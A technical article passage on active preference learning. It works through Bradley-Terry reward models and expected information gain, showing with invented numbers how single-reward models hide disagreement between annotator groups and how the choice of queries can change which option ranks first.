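# Single-mode reward posteriors and hidden annotator disagreement in active preference querying

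## Learning a reward from comparisons and choosing what to ask

Preference learning methods infer what people want from the choices they make. An annotator sees two outputs, such as two robot movements or two chatbot replies, and says which is better. A program uses many such answers to estimate a rule that can also score outputs nobody has compared. In active preference learning, the program also chooses which comparisons to ask about, because human answers are slow and expensive to collect. Most of these methods assume that all the answers reflect the same preferences.

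*Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) gives a household example in which that assumption fails. A robot arm has to put a banana on one of three shelves. The middle shelf is for fruit, but it is full, and the robot may knock other fruit off it. The top shelf has some space but is usually for cooked meals. The bottom shelf has plenty of space but is used for toys. Two users want the banana on different shelves, and neither is wrong. The researchers told the human participants in this task that there was no one correct choice. If a program pools both users' answers to infer a single preference, its data will be contradictory.

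### From answers to a reward function

A reward function gives each output or behaviour a number, higher for what people prefer. In robotics it is often a weighted sum. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, write it as R(ξ) = ω·Φ(ξ), where ξ is one complete movement of the robot, Φ(ξ) is a list of its measurable features and ω is a list of weights. For the banana, the features include the target shelf, the speed, where the gripper holds the fruit and whether anything fell. The program knows the features, so it only has to learn ω.

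Annotators do not answer with perfect consistency, so the program also needs a model of how rewards turn into choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring a to b is the logistic function of their reward difference:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

If the two rewards are equal, the chance is 50%. A difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls this the foundational preference model for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model against a reward function fitted to human comparisons. According to the paper, the formula assumes that only reward differences matter and that preferences are transitive (someone who prefers a to b and b to c will very probably prefer a to c), but both assumptions fail in practice.

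The notation also assumes that all annotators share one reward function, r. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) is typical of current work in using a single reward parameter for the whole target population, even though it studies the mismatch between that population and an automated judge. A single-reward model is one in which every annotator's answers come from the same reward function plus random noise.

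ω is unknown, so the program keeps a probability distribution over its possible values. After each answer, the program applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each candidate ω by the chance that an annotator with that ω would have given that answer, then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. The resulting distribution is the reward posterior, which is the starting point for the next question.

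### Expected information gain

Bıyık (2022) points out in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* that one answer to a pairwise question carries at most one bit of information. Choosing questions carelessly therefore wastes a good deal of annotators' time. Finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable in general, so programs greedily pick the question that looks best now, ask it, update the posterior and repeat.

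What "best" means is usually expected information gain, a criterion that *Optimal experimental design* (2024), a review of the field, traces to a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley. It is the average reduction in uncertainty about the parameters that the answer will bring, with uncertainty measured as entropy. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a foregone conclusion has none. Entropy over a long list of reward weights is hard to compute, though. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, instead use an equivalent form that needs only the entropy of the answer:

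expected information gain = H(answer) − average over ω of H(answer, given ω)

The first term is the entropy of the predicted answer under the current uncertainty about ω. The second is the entropy that would remain if ω were known, averaged over its possible values. Both forms equal the mutual information between the answer and the parameters.

To illustrate the formula, suppose the robot serves one user and only two reward functions are possible, each with probability one half. The middle shelf is worth 3 more than the bottom shelf under the "tidy" function, and 3 less under the "careful" one. Both functions assign equal reward to the left and right ends of the top shelf, and both rate the top shelf 3 above the floor. The program can ask about any of these pairs.

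| Question | Chance of the first option (tidy / careful) | Entropy of the predicted answer | Average entropy given the reward function | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle shelf or bottom shelf? | 95% / 5% | 1.00 bit | 0.28 bits | 0.72 bits |
| Left end or right end of the top shelf? | 50% / 50% | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit | 0 |
| Top shelf or floor? | 95% / 95% | 0.28 bits | 0.28 bits | 0 |

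Only the question about the middle and bottom shelves is worth asking. If the user picks the middle shelf, the probability of the tidy reward function rises from 50% to 95%, and asking the same question again would then yield only about 0.16 bits of information.

The left-or-right question shows why the second term is needed. The program cannot predict the answer at all, so the first term alone would favor asking it, but the user would choose at random and her reply would reveal nothing. Bıyık and colleagues describe the two terms as the robot's uncertainty and the human's. The best question for a single user makes the first large and the second small, which means that she knows her answer and the program cannot predict it.

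They compared information gain with an older rule, volume removal, which picks the question whose answer is expected to rule out the most candidate reward functions. Volume removal gives the shelf question and the left-or-right question the same score. Worse, it also gives the highest possible score to showing the user two identical movements. In their illustration, a robot learning how fast to move, anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second, asks whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1. The question splits the range in half, but the two speeds are too close for anyone to choose between them. Across their simulations, information gain learned faster than volume removal, and in a study with a physical robot, users found its questions easier.

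Some purposes call for questions that are hard to answer. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) argues that learning a person's preferences exactly requires seeing her decide cases arbitrarily close to the point where she is indifferent. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) also ask about near-ties, but their aim is to predict the preferred option correctly in every pair. For that aim, a pair needs no more answers once its estimated reward difference is clearly above or below zero, even if the estimate is still imprecise, so they ask about pairs where the sign of the difference is still in doubt. Both arguments depend on there being one true reward function, so that a near-tie means the person hardly cares. When two people with opposite tastes supply the answers, a near-tie in the fitted reward can occur even though both have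 firm preferences.

The same caution applies to information gain. Its second term measures how certain the annotator would be of their answer under each candidate reward function. This matches the annotator's actual certainty only if one of the candidates describes the annotator.

### Hidden context

The banana program is missing what Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call hidden context, which is anything that affects an answer but that the reward model does not receive as input. They write the reward as u(a, z), where a is the output and z is a hidden variable that varies from answer to answer. The program receives a but not z, so the data show only how often a beats another output b on average over z.

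The most obvious source of hidden context is which annotator answered. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Low-income students need to hear about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for them, while high-income students would rather read something else. If 80% of customers have high incomes and everyone chooses the response that suits them, 80% of the answers will favour the response without the grant information. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these answers would give that response a reward about 1.4 higher for every student.

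The criterion behind an answer can also be missing. Anthropic's public dataset of chatbot comparisons has one part in which annotators judged helpfulness and another in which they judged harmlessness. Once a developer merges the two, the reward model gets no information about which standard produced each answer. Hidden context can also include circumstances that the annotator knew but the program's input left out, such as the day of the week. Siththaranjan and colleagues also count ordinary lapses of judgement, which they represent as a random hidden amount added to each reward. By that definition, nearly all preference learning has hidden context. How much harm it does depends on whether the hidden variable shifts answers slightly at random or reverses whole groups of them.

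Sorting the answers by person would not remove all of the disagreement. Myers and colleagues point out that a usually timid driver may drive aggressively when in a hurry. Bıyık describes a driver who loses patience after another car cuts in front of her, and the next time prefers the movement that keeps the other car out. A single-reward model treats the change in her answers as noise.

### Three distributions

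The term "multimodal", meaning having several separate peaks, is used throughout this literature for quite different things. Three distributions are especially easy to confuse.

The posterior over one reward function is the program's belief about ω, assuming that a single ω explains every answer. If the reward is linear in ω, the Bradley-Terry model and a Gaussian (bell-shaped) prior always give a unimodal posterior, meaning one with a single peak. This is because the logarithm of each answer's probability, plotted against ω, never curves upwards, and the logarithm of the prior curves downwards everywhere, so their sum has only one peak. Contradictory answers move the peak and change its width, but they cannot split it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a closely related result for fitted scores, showing that the fitting problem has exactly one solution when it includes a quadratic penalty,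 which plays the same role as a Gaussian prior. The guarantee no longer holds if the prior has several peaks, or if the reward is a neural network that is not linear in its parameters.

A mixture model has several reward functions, each accounting for a share of the answers. Myers and colleagues use one for the banana. The posterior over its parameters is a belief about all the reward functions and shares together, and it can have several peaks. They illustrate this with a mixture of two reward functions in equal shares and two opposite answers, one preferring the value 50 to −50 and the other the reverse. Nearly all the probability falls into two regions. In one, the first reward function favours high values and the second favours low ones, and in the other the roles are swapped. As Bıyık notes, swapping the labels of the reward functions leaves every predicted answer unchanged, so each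 peak has a mirror image unless the modeller imposes an order on the functions. Two peaks therefore need not correspond to two subgroups, since a single peak already describes both.

The spread of rewards across the population is a fact about the annotators and doesn't depend on the program's posterior. The values that different people assign to one output, such as the banana on the bottom shelf, form a distribution. It has two peaks if half the household likes the idea and half dislikes it, and one if tastes vary gradually from person to person. Myers and colleagues use "multimodal reward" in this sense. More answers normally narrow the posterior, but they don't bring the annotators' preferences closer together. The program can therefore have a very narrow, single-peaked posterior around a reward function that describes neither of the two users it has been querying.

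Expected information gain always depends on a belief about unknowns that someone has to specify. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023) note in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* that it can be defined for almost any quantity, provided the model can simulate that quantity together with the answers. They also warn that the method works only as well as the model matches the process that produces the data. A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches that process. A single-reward model has no parameter for differences between annotators, so a question useful only for revealing those differences has zero expected information gain.

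## How a contested question comes to look uninformative

A contested question is a comparison on which groups of annotators hold opposite and fairly firm preferences. Before anyone has answered, a program with a single-reward model assigns a contested question as much expected information gain as any other, but that gain falls as answers come in. The calculation below shows how far and how fast it falls, using the Bradley-Terry model and invented round numbers rather than experimental data.

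### Two groups and one pair

Suppose a robot maker pools answers from many households about where to put the banana. Half of the users prefer the middle shelf to the bottom shelf and choose it with probability 0.9. The other half choose it with probability 0.1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these rates correspond to reward differences of +2.2 and −2.2. For each question the program picks a user at random, and it keeps no record of who answered. The middle shelf's expected share of the answers is

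0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

The single-reward model has one number for this pair, d, the reward of the middle shelf minus that of the bottom shelf. The answers are most probable when the logistic function of d equals the middle shelf's share of the answers. That function equals 0.5 at d = 0, so an even split gives an estimate of zero, just as it would if users did not care where the banana went. Real samples rarely split evenly, but a split of 55 to 45 moves the estimate only to about 0.2.

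The model also fits these answers well. When the answers are not linked to individual users, they look like fair coin tosses, which is what d = 0 predicts. More unlinked answers to the same pair will not reveal the mistake, because they look the same whether people are split or indifferent.

How quickly the posterior narrows depends on how sharply the logarithm of each answer's probability curves downwards as a function of d. This curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the model's predicted chance that the user picks the middle shelf, and it is the same whichever shelf the user picks. The posterior's precision, which is one divided by its variance, is approximately the curvature of the log prior plus the curvatures of all the answers.

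The product p(1 − p) reaches its maximum of 0.25 at p = 0.5. With a prior variance of 1, 100 evenly split answers raise the precision from 1 to 26, so the variance falls to about 0.04. If everyone agreed on the pair and chose the same option 90% of the time, each answer would add only 0.09 to the precision, and 100 answers would leave a variance of about 0.10. The posterior therefore narrows at least as fast around indifference as around any other value.

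A general theorem in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (Brunel, 2026) supports the approximation. It covers models in which the logarithms of the prior and the likelihood both curve downwards, as they do here. When the model can reproduce the data, its posterior approaches a Gaussian centred on the best-fitting value, with variance equal to one divided by the total curvature of the answers.

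For a narrow posterior, the expected information gain from the next answer is close to p(1 − p) × variance / (2 ln 2) bits. If the posterior is wide, the average in the information gain formula has to be computed numerically.

| Answers to the contested pair so far | Variance of d | Expected gain from the next answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.14 bits |
| 12 | 0.25 | 0.04 bits |
| 36 | 0.10 | 0.02 bits |
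| 100 | 0.04 | 0.007 bits |

The first row also describes any fresh pair whose reward difference has a prior variance of 1. After 100 answers to the contested pair, a fresh pair offers nearly twenty times as much information, so the program asks about the fresh pair instead.

Even splits occur in human data. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Mansoor, 2023) shows two comparisons from a set of human judgements about summaries. On a post about a road trip, 11 annotators chose each summary. On a post about dating a married man, all 22 chose the same one. The even split could mean that the annotators held firm opposite views or that they saw little difference between the summaries. With the same prior as before, a single-reward model would estimate a reward difference of 0 for the first pair, with a variance of 0.15, and about 2.2 for the second,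 with a variance of about 0.34. Yet one more answer would provide almost the same amount of information on either pair, about 0.026 bits on the first and 0.023 bits on the second.

The gains are similar because the split in the answers cancels out of the formula. Once the answers outweigh the prior, the variance after n answers is about 1 / (n × p(1 − p)). Putting that into the formula for the gain cancels p(1 − p) and leaves about 0.72 / n bits. Selecting questions by information gain therefore drops contested pairs at the same rate as pairs on which everyone agrees. This is sensible for the agreed pair, since a twenty-third answer would hardly change anything, but the program also stops querying a contested pair without having detected that there are two groups.

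### What the answer would say about the annotator

Now take a different unknown, namely which group the person answering belongs to. Suppose someone already knows that the groups choose the middle shelf 90% and 10% of the time. Before the answer, either group is equally likely. If the user picks the middle shelf, the probability that she belongs to the first group rises to 90%. The answer has an entropy of 1 bit when her group is unknown and 0.469 bits when it is known, so it carries

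1 − 0.469 = 0.53 bits

about her group. That is about 75 times the 0.007 bits in the last row of the table and nearly four times what a fresh pair offers.

The two figures measure information about different unknowns. The 0.007 bits are about the shared reward difference, while the 0.53 bits are about which group one annotator belongs to, which the single-reward model does not represent. The program's calculation is correct for the shared reward difference. The 0.53 bits have little practical value unless the program can use them, for instance to predict the same annotator's next answer.

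Some models let annotators differ only in how consistently they choose, which does not help here. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a common way of choosing whom to ask gives each annotator a rationality parameter, β, which multiplies the reward difference in the choice formula. Annotators with a high β choose consistently, and those with a β of zero guess. Changing a positive β makes a preference firmer or weaker but never reverses it, so no single reward difference can describe both groups of users. If the first group is larger and the program records who answers, the fitted reward will tend to follow the majority, and the best β for members of the minority is then zero. A program that looks for expert annotators would rate them as guessers and ask them less often, even though they are just as consistent as everyone else.

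Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) warn in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* that when the model is wrong, expected information gain may favour experiments that look informative under the model but teach less than expected. A contested pair has the reverse problem, because it looks uninformative but could teach a good deal about an unknown that the model leaves out.

Their remedy is to plan for the worst process within a set distance of the assumed one. The resulting update raises each answer's probability to a power α between 0 and 1, so every answer counts for less. With α = 0.5, 100 answers to the contested pair would narrow the posterior about as much as 50 normally do, leaving a variance of 0.07. The program therefore moves on later, but the posterior still narrows around zero because the model has no parameter for groups.

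Another approach is to score questions by how well their answers would distinguish rival models. *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (2023) proposes a measure for this, called expected discriminatory information. Using it here would first require specifying a rival model that includes groups. Even then, a single unlinked answer about the shelves would not help, since both models give each possible answer a probability of one half.

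### Uneven splits

The groups need not be equal in size. If 60% of users belong to the first group and 40% to the second, the middle shelf's share is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

The corresponding reward difference is 0.32. A single user with that reward would slightly prefer the middle shelf to the bottom one. The model assigns this mild preference to every user, although none of them has it. Each answer adds a curvature of 0.244, almost the maximum, so after 100 answers the variance is again about 0.04 and another answer would provide only about 0.007 bits, as before.

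An uneven split may do more damage than an even one, which at least leads the model to treat the shelves as equally good. If 60% of users prefer the middle shelf and 40% don't, the model considers it about 94% probable after 100 answers that the middle shelf is better, and further answers push this towards certainty. All else being equal, a robot that maximises the fitted reward will then choose the middle shelf every time, since even a small advantage settles the choice, although 40% of users reject that shelf nine times out of ten.

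### How skipping spreads to questions nobody has asked

A program with thousands of candidate pairs would seldom collect a hundred answers about the same pair. But most reward models share parameters between pairs, so answers to some questions also lower the value of asking others.

Suppose a linear reward has one weight for the height of the shelf and another for how slowly the arm moves. If two movements differ only in the shelf, their reward difference is the shelf weight times the height gap, regardless of the arm's speed or where the gripper holds the fruit. The 100 answers could therefore come from 100 different pairs, each shown once, with speed and grip varying between pairs but not within them. If the heights differ by one unit each time, the estimated shelf weight still ends up at zero with a variance of 0.04. A comparison of the same two shelves at a speed the program has never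 tried then offers only about 0.007 bits of information, so the program skips it.

Widening the height gap makes the question somewhat more informative again. Doubling the gap multiplies the variance of the reward difference by four and raises the expected gain to about 0.026 bits. The gap would have to be about five times the original for the question to be as informative as a fresh pair. Even then, the estimate for the contested feature would stay near zero, because the two groups would answer with near certainty in opposite directions and the pooled share would remain 50%. Curvature grows with the square of the gap, so only four of these answers would double the precision around zero.

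Pairs that mix contested and shared features show the same pattern less clearly. Suppose all users prefer slow movements to fast ones, with a reward difference of 2.2, the same as between the shelves.

| Comparison | First group | Second group | Pooled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle shelf or bottom shelf, same speed | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Slow or fast, same shelf | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Middle shelf and slow, or bottom shelf and fast | 99% | 50% | 74% |

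Fitting the first two rows requires a shelf weight of zero and a speed weight of 2.2. A single linear reward with those weights predicts 90% in the third row, where the true figure is 74%. No pair of weights fits all three rows, so the model is misspecified for the questions taken together, even though it could fit each one separately. Because of the disagreement about shelves, reducing the error in the third row means underestimating how much all users like slow movements.

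More answers will not correct this. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) shows that the posterior of a misspecified model concentrates around the parameter values whose predictions are closest to the data in Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) reports that, in ordinary parametric models, the posterior still becomes approximately Gaussian under misspecification, but its stated margins of error can be wrong by any amount. A narrow posterior over the shelf weight is therefore weak evidence that users are indifferent to shelves.

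The spread is more local in models without a fixed list of features. Houlsby and colleagues use a Gaussian process, a model in which similar outputs tend to have similar rewards, and derive from it the correlation between the reward differences of any two pairs. If a new pair has a correlation of 0.9 with the contested one, its variance falls from 1 to about 0.22 after the 100 answers, and its expected gain falls to about 0.04 bits. At a correlation of 0.5, its variance is still 0.76, so it remains worth asking about. The program therefore avoids pairs similar to the contested one but still asks about others, and it may encounter the same disagreement again in outputs that look very different.

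### Asking where the prediction is least certain

Maximum entropy sampling, which Houlsby and colleagues discuss, drops the second term of the information-gain formula, so the program asks about the pairs whose answers it can least predict. Statisticians proposed the method for measurements with equal noise everywhere, for which the second term is constant and doesn't affect the choice. Preference answers are noisier for some pairs than for others, as the left-or-right question showed, so dropping the term can change which pair the program asks about.

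Under this rule, the contested shelf question keeps its value because the entropy of its predicted answer starts at 1 bit and stays close to that after 100 or 10,000 answers. Even a 55 to 45 split leaves it at 0.99 bits. A new pair also starts at 1 bit, but a single answer moves its predicted chance to 59% and lowers its entropy to 0.98 bits. The program therefore keeps asking about the shelves. It gains only a more precise estimate of zero, and it asks fewer questions about pairs it could still learn from.

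Houlsby and colleagues tested the two rules on artificial classification data with a block of randomly labelled points on the boundary between two classes. Maximum entropy sampling did poorly because it ignored how noisy the labels were, while information gain avoided this problem. This is the right behaviour for random labels, which nobody can learn from. But answers to contested pairs have the same statistics as random labels, so information gain also avoids the pairs on which annotators disagree.

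Volume removal behaves like maximum entropy sampling here. In the form that Bıyık derives for pairwise questions, it chooses the pair with the most even predicted split. Zhao and Jun's rule of asking while the sign of the reward difference is in doubt would also keep returning to an evenly split pair, because the sign never becomes clear. With two groups of annotators, all three rules keep asking the contested question, while information gain largely stops asking it. A single-reward model fails to find the groups in either case.

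### When skipping does not happen

A program neglects a contested question only when it already has enough answers about that question or its features and another candidate offers more information. After 12 answers, the next one is still worth 0.04 bits, so the program asks the question again if every other candidate offers less. If the pairs share no parameters and the pool is small, the program works through all of them and asks about contested pairs roughly as often as uncontested ones.

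Uncertainty about other features can also bring a contested feature back into the questions. If the speed weight is still unknown, a question comparing a slow movement to the middle shelf with a fast one to the bottom shelf has a variance of about 1.04 and is worth asking. The program then receives conflicting answers from the groups again, but the single-reward model uses them mainly to estimate the speed weight.

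Some methods deliberately keep the belief from becoming too narrow. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, train a neural network with one Bradley-Terry reward and choose questions by information gain. The belief over the network's parameters is Gaussian, and the model lets the parameters drift between answers by a preset amount of random noise. If this added 0.001 to the variance of the shelf weight with each question, 100 questions about other matters would raise it from 0.04 to 0.14. The shelf question would then have an expected information gain of about 0.02 bits, and the method might ask it again. The answers would again split evenly, and the variance would shrink back.

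The prior matters too, because it may rule out indifference. The small program in the previous section allowed only two reward functions, tidy and careful, which favoured different shelves by 3. Each answer for the middle shelf multiplies the odds of "tidy" by about 20, and each answer for the bottom shelf divides them by the same amount. If users are evenly divided, the odds move up and down at random. After 100 questions, one shelf is typically ten answers ahead, which puts almost all the probability on one group's reward function. The program still stops asking about the shelves, but which group's reward function it settles on is due to chance.

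The calculation assumes that the model learns from individual answers, and majority voting changes the result. If a developer asks 101 users about each pair and keeps only the majority's choice, a population divided 60 to 40 will produce a label for the middle shelf about 95% of the time, so the model learns a strong preference instead of a mild one. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) compares how strongly reward models favour one response on pairs where annotators agreed, pairs that most annotators called a tie and pairs on which they disagreed.

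Finally, a program may have a rule for when to stop asking questions. Bıyık subtracts a penalty from each question's information gain and proves that, under this greedy approach, the program should stop when no question's gain exceeds its penalty. If the penalty is 0.01 bits, the contested pair's gain falls below it after about 70 answers. A program without such a rule would eventually return to the question about the shelves once it had settled everything else. A program with the rule stops for good, and in its records the population appears not to care where the banana goes.

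## The case for a single reward function

A developer can have good reasons to use a single-reward model even knowing that it overlooks groups with different preferences. Many products have to behave the same way for everybody. A robot leaves the factory with one default shelf for bananas, and a public information service gives every visitor the same answer to the same question. Somebody eventually has to decide how to combine the users' preferences, and a model with several reward functions only postpones that decision.

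A single reward also makes better use of scarce answers, because dividing them between groups leaves fewer for each group. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) contrasts Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the responses of two anonymous chatbots, with reward model training. The 130 chatbots on Chatbot Arena had each taken part in over 26,000 comparisons on average, while each response used to train a reward model usually appears in only one. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) derive error limits for a policy that serves several known groups, and each group's limit depends on how many answers its own members gave. If a group makes up 5% of users, a developer therefore needs about 20 times as many answers in total to reach the same limit for that group as for the whole population.

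Their method also requires each user's group memberships, during training and afterwards. A single-reward model works with anonymous answers, so annotators do not have to disclose anything about themselves.

Some disagreement is error, and a model that treated every careless click as a separate preference would be worse. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports a check in which graduate students rejudged a random sample of comparisons made by visitors to its voting site, looking up facts and spending three to five minutes on each. Visitors agreed with these experts 73% to 83% of the time. The experts agreed with each other on 90% of the comparisons in one set and 79% in the other. The paper attributes most of the gap between visitors and experts to visitors' mistakes, such as missing a factual error, but most of the disagreement between experts to prompts that have no correct answer. More careful annotators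 would disagree less often, but on this evidence they would still disagree on one comparison in every five to ten.

### Two active methods that assume one reward

Like Zhou and Biyik's method, most recent active methods for language models use a single reward function. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) builds preference datasets. For each prompt, 30 open-weight language models each write a response, and a reward model predicts how good each response is and how uncertain that prediction is. The system picks two responses, obtains a preference between them, and retrains the reward model after each batch.

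The uncertainty comes from an epistemic neural network, which is designed to estimate how reliable its own predictions are. Here it is several small networks that share a frozen language model. The average of their outputs is the reward, and the spread is the uncertainty. All of them fit a Bradley-Terry model to the same pooled answers. If annotators split evenly on a pair that has been queried many times, every network should learn a reward difference near zero, and the small spread would make the model look confident.

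Melikidze and colleagues compared nine methods for picking the two responses, using the roughly 60,000 prompts in the UltraFeedback dataset. They trained a chatbot on each resulting set of comparisons and tested it on mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general helpfulness. They also trained a separate reward model on each set and scored it on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. The table shows the improvement over the starting model, on scales from 0 to 1, for five of the methods.

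| Selection rule | Pair chosen | Chatbot gain | Reward model gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | The pair whose preference probability is least certain | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two responses, each the best under a random draw from the model's belief | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | The best response under one draw and the worst under another | 0.127 | 0.312 |
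| DeltaUCB | The pair with the largest plausible difference in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |

The last two rules, which Melikidze and colleagues introduced, improved the chatbot well over twice as much as random selection did. They did better with 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons than random selection did with 60,000. InfoMax, the rule closest to information gain, did worse than random selection for the chatbot. For the reward model, it beat random selection by 0.019, just below the 0.02 that the researchers count as significant. They found that rules designed to find the best response often compare two strong answers, which teaches the chatbot little.

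A language model supplied all these preferences. It scored each response from 1 to 5 on four qualities and preferred the one with the higher average. A single judge with a fixed scoring rule comes close to having one reward function, so the experiment shows how much active selection can save when the single-reward assumption roughly holds. It doesn't test what happens when annotators are divided. DeltaUCB would probably never select evenly contested pairs, because it favors large differences and their fitted difference is near zero.

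Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, take their selection rule from the older statistical theory of experimental design. They treat the last layer of the reward network as a linear reward. If d is the difference between two responses' features in that layer, and p is the predicted chance that the first response wins, a batch of pairs has the score

determinant of the sum over pairs of p(1 − p) · d dᵀ

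The factor p(1 − p) is the curvature from the shelf calculation, so pairs with unpredictable answers count for more. The determinant is large only when the differences point in many directions, so a batch of near-identical questions scores poorly. Statisticians call a design that maximises the determinant D-optimal.

The criterion is closely related to information gain, because the inverse of the summed matrix approximates the covariance of the reward posterior, and the entropy of a Gaussian depends on the log determinant of its covariance. One version of the rule adds the matrix from earlier answers, so it minimises the entropy remaining after the whole dataset. Like information gain, this version would treat a contested feature as settled once enough split answers had accumulated.

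Shen and colleagues tested eight selection methods on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, with responses from three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each round, they drew 500 prompts and used each method to select 125 to 1,000 comparisons from a pool of 20,000. Existing reward models simulated the annotators. The two D-optimal versions ranked unseen responses more accurately than the other methods and varied less between runs. The researchers plot this advantage as learning curves, so it can't be summarized in a single figure like those in the table. As in ActiveUltraFeedback, the simulated annotators did not include groups with opposing preferences, so the experiment couldn't test whether the method would miss such groups.

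### What the single reward measures

When annotators disagree, the fitted reward is still a definite summary of their answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it ranks outputs by Borda count, the average probability that an output beats another from the pool.

The proof uses a balance condition. At the best fit, an output's predicted wins, summed over all its opponents, must equal its actual wins. Raising an output's reward raises its predicted chance of winning against every opponent, so an output with more actual wins must have a higher reward. A quadratic penalty on the rewards changes the predicted totals but not this order. The theorem assumes unlimited answers, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a model that can give each output any reward.

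Borda count is arguably a fair compromise. It orders options by their average rank, which favours those with broad support and smooths over sharp disagreement (*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, 2026). The developer of a product with one default behaviour may want this.

Borda count differs from average utility because it ignores how much people care. In the college-admissions example, where 80% of students have high incomes, suppose including the Pell Grant information raises each low-income student's utility by 10 and lowers each high-income student's utility by 1. Average utility then rises by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. But if there are only two responses to compare, the one with the information wins 20% of the time and ranks last. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Borda count averages each person's percentile for an output, which is where the output falls in that person's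 ranking of all outputs, so even an output that someone desperately needs can get no more than the top percentile from her.

If hidden context adds random amounts to the rewards, independently and with the same distribution for every output, then under mild conditions the fitted reward ranks outputs by average utility. Ordinary annotator carelessness can resemble this kind of noise, which strengthens the case for a single reward function. Disagreement between opposing groups of annotators does not resemble it, because that disagreement is concentrated on particular outputs.

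Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities when people choose the option they value more every time. Noisy choices carry some information about strength of preference, since people choose less consistently when they care less. Extending a result by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, Brodkey and colleagues calculate how much average utility can still be lost, measured as the ratio of the best fixed policy's average utility to that of a policy learned from one comparison per user. If people facing the largest possible difference in utility choose the better option 73% of the time, no method can guarantee a ratio below about 1.08. If they choose it 99% of the time, that limit rises to about 2.3.

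A defender of the single reward can reply that average utility is not neutral either. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They propose keeping the simplicity of a single score but giving each output a distribution of rewards, which would at least show where people differ.

It is also not always true that one policy must serve everyone. In an example by Brodkey and colleagues, two equally large groups each value a different one of two responses at 1 and the other at 0. No fixed policy can average above 0.5, but a policy that is given each user's group averages 1. Chatbots with user accounts can often adapt in this way, but a shared robot or a public notice cannot. The researchers also tested their method on human ratings of four coffees, from which they simulated one comparison per person. In the worst-served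 group, the best single policy for that group had 1.08 times the average utility of their method's policy, and 1.28 times that of a standard method that ignores groups.

### How the choice of questions changes the winner

For active querying, the theorem's most important condition is that pairs are sampled uniformly. An active method is useful because it asks about some pairs more often than others. The results in the following example are calculated from invented rankings of three responses.

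| Share of annotators | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | A | B | C |
| 40% | B | C | A |
| 10% | C | A | B |

If everyone answers according to their ranking, A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and A and C tie. Averaged over both opponents, B wins 65% of its comparisons, A 55% and C 30%. If pairs are sampled uniformly, a Bradley-Terry model therefore ranks B first, even though 60% of annotators prefer A to B.

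When the program asks about some pairs more often than others, the fit still balances predicted and actual wins, but it weights each pair by how often it comes up. The table gives the fitted reward of A minus that of B for several mixes of questions, assuming unlimited answers.

| A against B | A against C | B against C | Reward of A minus reward of B | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | One third | One third | −0.28 | B |
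| 50% | 25% | 25% | 0 | Tie |
| 80% | 10% | 10% | +0.29 | A |

The annotators' preferences are the same in every row, but the mix of comparisons differs. In the first row, B's large win over C outweighs its loss to A. In the last row, most of the data compare A with B, so the model mainly has to match A's 60% share. Collecting more answers would not make the rows agree, because each mix leads to its own stable result.

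Some selection rules do concentrate on A and B. After a uniform first batch, the model gives B a 57% chance of beating A, while the leading option in each of the other two pairs has a 67% or 73% chance. A program that picks the pair whose prediction is closest to 50% therefore asks about A and B. Their prediction stays the closest to 50% even after A takes the lead, so the program keeps asking about them and A ends up first. A rule that looks for the best response would tend to compare the same two. A D-optimal rule distorts the result less. With the values fitted to the uniform batch, it would give the three pairs about 37%, 34% and 29% of the questions, and B would stay first.

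The problem isn't limited to three options. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* that when the Bradley-Terry model is misspecified, different ways of choosing pairs can produce different rankings even with unlimited data. Either winner in the example can be defended, since B has the best average rank and A loses to nobody head to head. But a developer who adopted a selection rule to save money may not realise that it also decides between the largest group's favourite and the compromise.

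### Reweighting and random questions

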